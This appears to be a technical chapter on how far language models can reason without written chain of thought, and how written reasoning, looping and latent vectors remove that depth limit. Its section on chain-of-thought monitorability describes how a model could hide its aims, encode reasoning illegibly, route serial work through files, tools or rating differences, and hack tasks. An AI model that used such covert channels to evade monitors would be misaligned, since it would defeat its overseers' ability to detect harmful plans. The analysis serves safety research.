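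## How far leading models get without written reasoning

Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of most leading models as they can with a small chess network, but they can test which questions a model still gets right when it must answer immediately. To compare very different tasks on one scale, they often use the time people need to complete each task. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model solves at a 50% success rate without a chain of thought (CoT).

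### How the horizon is measured

The method comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR first used it for models that could reason in writing. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues applied it to models that couldn't reason in writing. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions about mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects.

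Prompts and restrictions on the output format made each model begin with its answer. The main results include only questions with short answers, because a longer answer takes many forward passes and the model can reason while writing it, for example in code comments.

Each question also needs a figure for how long a person takes to answer it. For some benchmarks, Ward and colleagues used measured times or ran small trials in which people could use a calculator and paper but no language model. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples.

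The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% toward 0% as tasks get longer. If h is the horizon and s is the steepness of the curve, the predicted success rate on a task that takes people t minutes is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

When the task length t equals the horizon h, the predicted success rate is 50%. With a horizon of 3 minutes and a steepness of 0.5, a model would solve 63% of one-minute tasks and 18% of one-hour tasks. The success rate therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, and a model can solve many tasks longer than its horizon and fail many shorter ones.

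### Three minutes, doubling about once a year

In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems. Ward and colleagues got about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 on their broader set of tasks. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random selections of benchmarks, questions and answers, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

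Ward and colleagues find that the horizon without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (confidence interval 167 to 691 days). The trend changed little when they left out any one model or used only questions with measured human times. On METR's software tasks, where models can reason in writing, the horizon has doubled about every 182 days. The two trends were similar until GPT-4. Ward and colleagues say the trends diverged because most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning.

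They also measured each question's difficulty by how much written reasoning OpenAI's o3-mini needed to answer it, rather than by human times. The model attempted each question eight times, and they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. GPT-5.5 answers half the questions correctly when that number is about 1,500.

That doesn't mean GPT-5.5 fits 1,500 dependent steps into one pass. Many of o3-mini's tokens are ordinary words that contribute little to the computation, and some of its steps could run in parallel. There may also be a much shorter route to the same answer, just as doubling shortens the walk through a thousand doors to ten rounds.

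### Why GPT-6 Astra's horizon is hard to pin down

In September 2026 the same research project ran 37 of the benchmarks on GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier trend had pointed to 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

These figures are rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The best fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks has a horizon of 2.5 hours and a steepness of only 0.28. On that curve, Astra would solve 80% of one-minute tasks, 56% of one-hour tasks and 35% of 24-hour tasks. The curve is so flat that an error of five percentage points in the success rate would change the horizon by a factor of about two.

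To make the curve steeper, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the best estimate to 19 minutes, but the estimate depends heavily on how many imaginary benchmarks they add. The table gives the median horizon from repeating the calculation on random selections of the data, with the imaginary tasks starting at two hours.

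| Imaginary benchmarks | Median horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours |
| 1 | 1.1 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes |
| 10 | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes |

The researchers argue that Astra would almost certainly fail very long tasks, since it already fails many puzzles that take people a few minutes. That is plausible for 32-hour tasks but much less certain for two-hour ones. They added ten imaginary benchmarks to balance the ten that Astra had nearly mastered, a reasonable number, though they could easily have chosen another. When they instead left out the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, their estimate was 9 minutes. This is probably too low, because the excluded benchmarks contain many of the tasks that Astra does best.

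The length of task that Astra solves 80% of the time depends much less on these choices. The best fit is one minute without the imaginary benchmarks and a minute and a half with them. So even if Astra's 50% horizon is 20 minutes or more, it is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated 30 minutes for Astra. This agrees with the researchers' range, but the estimate covers only mathematics, one of Astra's strongest subjects. Some of the improvement over earlier models may also come from a different prompt, which told Astra not to plan or check and to give its answer as the first token. The researchers found that this prompt helped draw out its abilities.

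### An uneven set of abilities

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. The gains varied widely by task.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following up to ten lookups in a row | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (working out the rule behind a grid pattern) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
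| Tower of London (planning how to rearrange balls on pegs) | 37% | 70% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version of ARC-AGI-1) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle similar to sudoku, with arithmetic) | 3% | 15% |

With a separate curve fitted to each benchmark, Astra's median horizon was 24 minutes on competition mathematics, 90 seconds on sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen. The network has the same layers for every task, yet its horizon on mathematics is about a hundred times its horizon on KenKen. Minutes of human work therefore do not convert into serial steps at a fixed rate.

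People can take a long time to solve a mathematics problem because they try several wrong approaches first. A network trained on a huge number of problems may recognize the right approach at once and do much of the arithmetic in parallel. In a number puzzle, each blank often depends on the previous one, so there is less to recognize and more to work out in order. But knowledge isn't always enough, since crosswords depend heavily on it and Astra got only 24% of them right.

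The perfect score on lookups shows that Astra has learned a reliable method that fits into its layers, but it doesn't show whether that method takes ten steps one after another. Doubling can cover ten lookups in four rounds, so a network much shallower than Astra could have enough depth.

### Separating sequence from recall

Suppose we want the sum of the ages at which five composers died. A person has to remember or look up the ages one at a time, so five composers take longer than two. A network can recall all five ages at once because none depends on another, so the additional composers add hardly any serial work.

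Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* compares questions that ask for the sum of two facts with questions that use the sum to look up a third. Claude Opus 4.5 got 86% right when asked for a sum, such as an element's atomic number plus the age at which someone died. It got only 7% right when asked to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, though a person with a periodic table could do that extra step in a few seconds. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The harder questions left atomic numbers out of the facts to be added, but that small difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

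The models were also better at adding several recalled facts than at following a chain of the same number of facts, although the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. Recalling and adding facts in one pass is still harder when there are many of them, even if they don't depend on one another.

Greenblatt tested longer chains with questions built from facts such as who won an award in a given year and which state was the nth to join the United States. A three-hop question might be "What is the state flower of the nth state to join the United States, where n is the age at which Pushkin died?" The table shows the share of questions each model got right.

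| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than guessing on four-hop questions. The results for Opus 4 and Gemini are with filler tokens, which raised Gemini's accuracy on two-hop questions by 14 points. Gemini's interface doesn't let users turn reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the interface reporting it.

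A correct answer doesn't always mean that a model followed the chain. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the correct answer, the United States, because her name often appears near the country's. They therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Greenblatt reduced the problem by combining unrelated facts and ensuring that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

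Testing models on invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues did, rules out such shortcuts more firmly, but it may underestimate what models can do with facts they know well.

Having to recall facts also limits how many hops a model can make. When Greenblatt put all the facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 followed three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. With facts it had to remember, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, which got only 31% of two-hop questions right. One likely reason recall is harder is that networks store facts in particular layers, while attention can read the prompt at every layer.

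### Astra on longer chains

Subramani wrote 24 new questions and asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, each one at least 20 times. Four of the questions involve a capital whose airport is named after an inventor, and ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. These four differ only in how they identify the capital. Each dependent fact or operation counts as one step.

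| How the question identifies the capital | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Neither model decoded a message in a made-up cipher from a single example. Subramani had suspected that Astra's long time horizon came from training on the test problems, but considered this much less likely after Astra did so well on new questions.

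Subramani estimates that people who know all the facts could answer even the hardest of these questions in less than two minutes. Astra fails the hardest question 80% of the time, yet it solves half of the mathematics problems that take people 24 minutes. A planner that had to work through six unfamiliar dependent steps might therefore fail at tasks well within Astra's time horizon, while one that could rely on a familiar strategy might succeed at tasks far beyond it.

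This also complicates attempts to measure risk in minutes of human reasoning. Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to work out whether it is being tested, but probably not to form a complex long-term plan to gain power. Such judgments depend more on how much of the work is sequential than on how long it would take a person.

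### Calculations with no facts to recall

LatentMathBench requires almost no recall. The model sees a random series of simple calculations, such as b = b − d followed by c = d − b, and must give the final value of one variable. A short comment after each line gives the network extra positions where it can work out the new value. At a 50% success rate, Astra solves series about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol does and seven times as long as GPT-4 does. Anthropic's interface blocked attempts to run the test on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

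The benchmark's author later found that these scores overstated how many calculations Astra does. In some long series with a single variable, Astra could predict the result without doing every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because they can rule out many results or erase earlier differences. For example, multiplying by zero makes every earlier step irrelevant, and dividing by 3 and rounding down gives the same answer for 6, 7 and 8.

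One new version therefore only swaps the values of variables, and a second uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit. These operations don't restrict the possible results in the same way, so the most obvious tricks stop working. All the models did worse, but Astra could still handle series about three times as long as any other model tested could.

The author considers the version with one variable and no multiplication or division the best test of purely serial calculation. It blocks guessing but can't rule out parallel work. If the values stay within a small range, a network could merge neighboring calculations in pairs, as it can with shuffles. With four variables, the swaps have a constant-depth method because the permutations of four items form a solvable group. The test measures how long a chain a model can handle, but a model may handle a longer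 chain either by doing more steps in sequence or by shortening the chain better.

The order of the steps may help explain why Astra handles fewer steps in Subramani's questions than in LatentMathBench. LatentMathBench lists the calculations in the order the network needs them, so each has its own positions in the prompt. In the question about Einstein's birthplace, the first fact the network needs comes at the end, leaving only a few positions to work on the rest of the chain. The network therefore has less width available, but the same number of layers. Subramani's questions are also harder because they require recalling rare facts.

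### Rising scores at a similar depth

If the horizon doubled every 373 days, it grew about eightfold in the three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. Astra's horizon is probably another 5 to 13 times longer. But OpenAI says Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. Unless the horizon rises extremely steeply with depth, extra depth can explain only a small part of this growth.

Deeper models usually also have more weights and more training, so comparing models with different numbers of layers wouldn't easily show how much depth matters. The small networks that multiplied lists of permutations give cleaner evidence. Extra layers let them handle longer lists, but differences in training mattered a lot even at the same depth.

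Better knowledge and learned judgment probably explain much of the progress on mathematics, where recognizing the right approach can save many steps, but they can't easily explain the progress on LatentMathBench, whose calculations are random. There, Astra must be doing more steps in sequence, merging more of them, or making fewer mistakes.

Subramani suggests that Astra may benefit from running the same layers more than once, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra does this. A network may reach an intermediate answer only after the layers that store the next fact have run. Running those layers again would give it another chance to look up that fact. Repeating layers would therefore make the same total depth more useful for recalling one fact after another, a difference that counting layers wouldn't show.

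These explanations are all consistent with the theoretical limits on a single pass, but they suggest that earlier models failed at many tasks they had enough layers to do. A developer who finds that an approval predictor can't work through a five-step plan in one pass therefore can't assume that the next version will also fail, even if it has the same number of layers.

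## How writing out reasoning removes the limit

A model that fails a question in one pass may need to write only a word or two before answering. GPT-6 Astra did much better on one of Subramani's questions when the question included the name "Ulm" than when it referred to the city only as Einstein's birthplace. A model that can first write "Ulm" can turn the harder version into the easier one. A model that writes enough before answering can avoid the depth limit altogether.

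### From the last layer back to the first

If an 80-layer network finds an intermediate result at layer 60, only the 20 layers above can use it within that pass. But if the network outputs the result as a token, the program appends the token to the text, and the next pass receives it as input before layer 1, so all 80 layers can use it. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

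A network that writes T tokens before its answer can do T + 1 forward passes in sequence. With 1,000 tokens, the longest chain of dependent layers in an 80-layer network grows from 80 to about 80,000. The chain reaches this maximum only if each token depends on earlier results, and filler tokens don't depend on them.

One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers has 64,000. Later passes can still read the earlier vectors, but only in layers above the one that produced them. To pass a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to fit it into one or more tokens.

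In the cup-tracking example, shuffle A again rotates the cups in positions 1, 2 and 3, and shuffle B rotates those in positions 3, 4 and 5. Given the list A, B, A, B, the network writes down the combined effect of all the shuffles so far after each one.

| Next shuffle | Where the cups that started in positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are now |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| B | 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 |
| A | 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 |
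| B | 4, 5, 2, 3, 1 |

If the vocabulary has a token for each of the 60 permutations in A5, the network can write each row as one token. Attention fetches the previous product and the next shuffle, and the feed-forward block looks up the new product in a table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries. The size of the table doesn't depend on the length of the list.

A network can also write out a search as text. Suppose a maze has corridors 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–6 and 6–7, and the exit is at point 7. The network starts at point 1 and writes 2, then 4, which is a dead end. It goes back to point 2 and tries 5, another dead end, then goes back to 1 and writes 3, 6 and 7. At each step, it only has to find the most recent point in its text with an unvisited neighbor. It can check all the corridors at once to do this, so no pass has to look more than one corridor ahead.

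### What each chain length adds

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's value. The vector that marks each position also stores the next gate's type and the locations of its two inputs, so attention can fetch the inputs and the feed-forward block can combine them. For the circuit (w OR x) AND (y OR z), when only w is 1, the transformer writes 1, 0, 0. The number of tokens depends on the circuit's size rather than its depth, so the transformer also writes out gates that a wide network could compute in parallel.

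Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The network writes one token per step, recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text never shows the whole tape, so the network has to work out which symbol the machine reads next. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the network adds up the moves to find the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

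Attention averages the machine's moves rather than summing them, so the same position can produce different values. A machine three cells to the right of its start has an average move of 0.3 after 10 steps but 0.15 after 20. The network pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of steps, giving (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These pairs point in the same direction and differ only in length, so normalization makes them identical.

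Conversely, if a transformer reads an input of length n and writes T tokens, a Turing machine can simulate it in time roughly proportional to T² + n². Together, these results show how a transformer's computational power grows with the length of its chain of thought.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
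| Proportional to n | Every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a finite automaton can recognize; this includes tracking cups |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a route connects two points in a maze with one-way corridors |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, including circuit evaluation and planning in Markov decision processes |

A logarithmic chain adds little, even though 20 tokens allow 21 passes. Li and colleagues explain that a circuit can try every possible chain at once. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are about a million chains of 20 tokens. For each chain, the circuit checks in parallel whether the network would have written each token given the ones before it. Only one chain passes all the checks, and the circuit outputs its answer.

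Short chains can still help in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 chains of 20 tokens, far too many for any real circuit to check. The theorem is about how computational power grows with input length, and a model that writes "Ulm" still gets another full forward pass.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that transformers can solve more problems with n^1.01 chain-of-thought tokens than with n, and that the same holds for any exponent above 1. Earlier results already implied that n^9 tokens are more powerful than n. If n^1.01 tokens were no more powerful than n, then padding the inputs with blank symbols would show that n^1.02 tokens were no more powerful than n^1.01, and so on up to n^9, which would contradict those earlier results.

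Training may not find the weights that these theorems describe. The constructions also use idealized attention or slightly modified normalization, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. A chain of polynomial length can be impractically long. For example, a chain of n³ steps would have a billion steps for an input of 1,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to write chains, and trained others to predict the same intermediate results at each position without reading them back. On lists of permutations from S5, the networks without chains mostly did no better than guessing, while those with chains did well. In another task, the network had to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime each time. Starting from 2 with the prime 11, this gives 4, 5, 3, 9. With a chain, even a single layer was enough. Since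 both groups saw the intermediate results during training, the chains must have helped by letting the networks reuse them.

### How long the chain has to be

A transformer can track n shuffles by writing out n tokens, but fewer might be enough. If NC1 is larger than TC0, the number of tokens must grow faster than log n. Stronger bounds are hard to prove for ordinary transformers, so researchers have proved them for simplified ones.

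In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers whose attention heads each read exactly one position need chains of thought at least proportional to the input length for parity, multiplication, finding the median of a list and finding a route through a maze. If the chain were much shorter than the input, someone could choose values for a tenth of the input that kept the attention heads from reading the rest. The answer would then not depend on the other bits, which is impossible for parity because flipping any bit changes the answer.

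Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, instead limit how much information can cross any point in the text while the network computes one token. In their model, deciding whether most bits are 1, or whether a route connects two points, requires a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the input's length. Following k pointers, each giving the location of the next, takes only k tokens, however long the input is.

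Parity needs a long chain in the first model but none in the second. Parity is addition modulo 2, and small transformers trained by He and colleagues learned a similar task, adding 128 numbers modulo 60 in one pass. A single majority gate can decide whether most bits are 1. These bounds therefore reflect how each model simplifies attention, and a long chain doesn't prove that a task is serial. A transformer may write at length because it can't gather enough information in one pass, or because it never learned a parallel method.

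Real models do use longer chains for larger inputs. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on three tasks, including the two above, with size settings from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to problem size. But the model often wrote more than it needed. On two of the tasks, 200 words of reasoning were enough for near-perfect accuracy even at the largest size, while limits of 50 and 100 words were too short.

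Developers can shorten a model's chain of thought, but He et al. conclude that no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a fixed number of tokens that works for inputs of every length.

### One long chain or many short ones

A model can write many short chains of reasoning and take a vote instead of writing one long chain. Mirtaheri and colleagues compare the two on mazes. The simplest maze has two separate paths of length L, and the model has to say which of two exits is on the same path as the start. They treat each step of a chain as a query that reveals one point's neighbors. L − 1 queries are always enough, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the chance of a correct answer is exactly 50%, and a vote among even a million such chains doesn't improve it.

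This analysis assumes that a model can't look further ahead within a pass, for example by doubling. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved this for transformers, but their experiments fit it. They trained four-layer networks on mazes with a row of junctions. A short path and a long path connect each junction to the next, and each junction also leads to a dead end. Some networks learned from examples of the shortest route, and others from examples of a search that backtracks.

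On the largest mazes, the networks trained to backtrack always found a valid route, while those trained on shortest routes never did. The second group couldn't tell which corridor was right, so they effectively guessed at every junction. Their chance of guessing the whole route was 1 in 768. Even with a perfect way to recognize a correct route, they would need about 530 attempts for a 50% chance of finding one, and each extra junction would multiply that number by four.

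Further training can teach a network to search in text without giving it examples of how to search. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a network trained on direct routes through smaller mazes and repeatedly trained it on its own successful chains. Some of these succeeded because the network had happened to backtrack. Over four rounds, its success rate rose from 21% to 92% and its chains grew longer.

Parallel attempts can still help once each chain is long enough. Three open-weight language models with 32 billion parameters needed about a thousand tokens per chain to do better than guessing on a similar maze. Beyond a certain length, sampling more chains improved accuracy with less compute than lengthening each one.

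### What a monitor can learn from the text

If a harmful plan takes more serial steps than fit into one pass, an ordinary transformer has to write out some of the intermediate steps as text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see this as an opportunity for safety and propose automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehavior. The argument wouldn't apply to a network that feeds its internal vectors back to the first layer instead of text.

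Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models that need to write out their reasoning to do a task and models that only tend to write it out. In some tests, models that were exploiting flaws in a task wrote phrases such as "Let's hack". It's unclear how many of these models needed to write anything. A model that writes out its intentions only from habit could stop, but one that can't do the task without writing would have to put at least some of its work into text.

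The theorems support the claim that a model needs to write out its reasoning, but only for tasks that require more serial steps than fit into one forward pass. They don't show that people can read this reasoning or that it reveals the model's goals, though people often treat the three claims as one. Which tasks require written reasoning depends on the model, since a newer model may do in its layers what an older one had to write down.

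As He and colleagues note, their theorems don't require a chain to be readable or faithful. In the cup example, we could replace the 60 tokens for the running products with 60 unrelated English words. The chain would work just as well, but it would look like nonsense to anyone who didn't know which word stood for which product. Korbak and colleagues expect chains to be readable because models learn to write from human text. They warn that this could change if developers do much more training that rewards only the final result, or train models to produce shorter or more acceptable-looking reasoning.

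When a chain of reasoning is readable, checking it can take much less depth than writing it. A single pass can check a hundred running products at once, because each depends only on the previous product and the next shuffle. He et al. point out that this works only if each written step follows easily from earlier ones. If the model did a lot of serial work between two steps without writing it down, a one-pass monitor may be unable to check the result.

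Even a readable and correct chain of thought may not reveal the model's aim. A model might work out in detail when nobody is watching a server, and the text could be the same whether the model was planning maintenance or a theft. Choosing the aim may take only a few serial steps, which the model could do inside each forward pass without writing them down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden. They also say that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

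Some experimental evidence supports all three claims in practice. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites Emmons et al. (2025) as showing that when tasks are hard enough, models have to use their chains of thought and so reveal their reasoning. This is encouraging, but it describes how particular models write, and later training could change that. The paper therefore proposes tracking legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the chain, and coverage, whether the chain contains the reasoning behind the answer.

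An approval predictor that outputs only a rating has no chain of thought to monitor. Letting it write out its reasoning before it gives a rating would allow much longer searches, including harmful ones, but those searches would have to leave some trace in the text.

### Agents that reread their own notes

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, for example by running commands, reading the results and saving notes. Everything it reads enters the network at the first layer, so notes and results can extend a serial computation just as a chain of thought does. An agent could write a short chain of thought, save its conclusion in a file and continue from there the next day. The whole search could run for weeks even if each chain looked trivial.

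The argument that long serial work must pass through text applies to everything that goes back into the model, including files, code comments and messages from other agents. A monitor that reads only the text labeled as reasoning would miss much of this work.

Tools can also do serial work outside the network. An agent could write a ten-line program that tries a billion plans one after another and prints the best. A monitor reading the agent's text would see the program and its result, but not the billion steps. To find out what the search was for, it would have to understand how the program scores plans, which may be harder than following a written argument.

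A network that writes no notes can still be part of such a loop. Suppose an approval predictor rates actions, a system carries out the highest-rated one, and the next prompt describes what happened. If the prompt also lists earlier ratings, the predictor could send information to its later passes through small differences in those ratings, such as giving 0.73 instead of 0.74. Leaving out the earlier ratings would remove the most direct route, but the results of the actions it favored could still carry some information.

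## How recurrence removes the limit inside the network

A transformer can get a result from a late layer back to an early one by writing a token, but a designer can also connect the two layers directly, so that the network's vectors pass through the layers again without being turned into text. Researchers call this recurrence. An approval predictor with such a connection could work through a long search and still output only a rating. How much depth it would gain depends on where the vectors are sent and how many times.

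### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights but only eight layers. Two layers turn the prompt into a set of vectors e, four layers form the loop, and two more produce the prediction. The loop starts from random vectors s(0) and repeatedly computes

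s(i) = R( e, s(i−1) )

where R stands for the four looped layers. The vectors e enter again on every loop, so the network always has access to the original question. After r loops the network has applied 4r + 4 layers, which makes 132 layers for 32 loops.

The number of loops varied at random during training, so the same weights work with few or many loops. All the tests in the table are multiple-choice, and random guessing scores 25%.

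| Loops | Layers applied | SciQ (science facts) | HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | MMLU (exams in many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47% | 29% | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 20 | 80% | 43% | 28% | 23% |
| 8 | 36 | 92% | 59% | 35% | 25% |
| 16 | 68 | 94% | 65% | 38% | 31% |
| 32 | 132 | 94% | 65% | 38% | 31% |

Running Huginn for 32 loops instead of 16 adds 64 layers but barely improves accuracy. The point where the gains stop depends on the task and the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, they stopped after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, but after about 32 when it contained 25 or more. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, Huginn solved none of the problems with one loop and 42% with 32. It also wrote out its reasoning on these problems, so the loops weren't its only source of depth.

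The gains stop partly because the vectors often settle. Each loop applies the same function, so once a loop leaves the vectors unchanged, every later loop will too. Extra loops then add layers but no useful steps. Geiping and colleagues found that the vectors for many tokens settle, while those for others keep moving in cycles.

In another test, the model stopped looping once its prediction had almost stopped changing. It ran 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for questions about high-school mathematics. The number of loops a model uses is therefore a poor guide to how many dependent steps a question needs.

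Looping suits methods that repeat the same operation. Each round of doubling, for example, works like the one before, so a looped network can learn the round once, while an ordinary network has to learn it separately in each layer. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that, on synthetic reasoning problems, a few layers looped many times nearly matched a network with the same total depth and separate weights for every layer.

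### What loops add in theory

A fixed number of loops doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0, because each loop is equivalent to adding more layers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, with D = 10 for the circuit that adds n numbers, a network that applies 132 layers has a circuit of depth 3,831. This depth stays the same however long the prompt is.

The bound disappears if the number of loops grows with the input. When the number of loops grows with log n, a transformer can use doubling to track cups or search a maze of any size. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that if the number grows as a power of log n, transformers with enough filler tokens can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits of similar depth can solve. These transformers still can't solve circuit evaluation or the other P-complete problems, unless standard conjectures are wrong.

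With more loops, a looped transformer can solve even those, because it can simulate a chain of thought. Suppose an ordinary transformer would write T tokens before answering. Saunshi and colleagues' construction adds T blank positions after the prompt and runs T loops. Each loop computes an update at every position, but a mask keeps only the update to the next blank. After the first loop, the first blank holds the first token the ordinary transformer would have written. The second loop uses that result to fill the second blank, and so on. Chains of polynomial length are enough to solve every problem in P, so polynomially many loops are also enough, and none of the intermediate steps have to be written as text.

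A developer who fixes an approval predictor at four loops therefore keeps the TC0 guarantee, with a larger constant. If the network's own computation determines the number of loops, with no maximum, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Vectors in place of words

Hao and colleagues introduced a different kind of feedback in 2024 with Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After reading a question, the network feeds its last vector into the first layer at the next position, instead of picking a token. It repeats this for several steps before it starts writing. Coconut's training starts from written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with vectors (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, 2026).

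*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares Coconut with looped designs and notes that each of Coconut's latent steps runs through the layers once and takes up one position. Ten latent steps therefore provide the same depth as ten written tokens. But the vector that a latent step passes on can hold far more information than a written token, and people can't read the vector.

A vector's extra room can make a search shorter, because one vector can hold a sum of the embeddings of several points. In the maze with corridors 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–6 and 6–7, the written search from point 1 visited 2, 4, 5, 3 and 6 one at a time before it reached the exit at 7. With vectors, the first latent step holds points 2 and 3, the second adds 4, 5 and 6, and the third adds 7. At each step, attention finds every corridor that leads away from a point in the sum and adds the point at its other end.

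In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), Zhu, Hao and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can search a maze this way in a number of steps equal to the greatest distance between any two points. The best known method with written tokens takes a number of steps proportional to n² for a maze of n points. The transformer takes fewer steps because it searches in parallel within each one, so it has the usual limits of parallel search. A vector can keep track of which of 100 points the search has reached, but not which of the 10^30 settings of 100 switches it has reached.

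### State carried along the text

Recurrent layers keep a state, which is a list of numbers that each new token updates. After 1,000 tokens, the state has been updated 1,000 times in a row, but in some designs these updates add far less serial depth than 1,000 steps.

State-space models such as Mamba update each number h in the state by a rule of the form

h(t) = a(t)·h(t−1) + b(t)

where a(t) and b(t) depend on the layer's inputs but not on h. Suppose one token doubles h and adds 1, and the next triples it and adds 4. Together they multiply h by 6 and add 7, whatever h was. A computer can therefore merge the updates in pairs before it knows the state, just as it can merge shuffles. Mamba uses this to process a whole text in parallel.

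A threshold circuit of constant depth can compute the final state under this rule. Written out, the final state is a sum in which each b is multiplied by all the a's after it. Threshold circuits can multiply n numbers in constant depth, so the circuit can compute all these products at once and then add them. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal used this kind of argument in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) to show that such models are also limited to TC0. If NC1 is larger than TC0, these models, like transformers, can't track five cups through every series of shuffles.

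A layer can avoid this limit if its updates mix the numbers in the state. For example, if the state lists the five cups and each token multiplies it by a matrix that rearranges the list, one layer can track the cups directly. But any two of these matrices can be multiplied into one, so a parallel computer can combine all the updates in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For depth to grow in proportion to the text, the updates must be harder to combine, as they are when each one is a stack of transformer layers.

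Zhang and colleagues built a network of this kind. Its first layers, the encoder, process the text in parallel, as an ordinary transformer does. The remaining layers, the decoder, process one token at a time, and their final vector for each token becomes part of their input for the next. With four decoder layers, a text of 1,000 tokens creates a chain of 4,000 layers.

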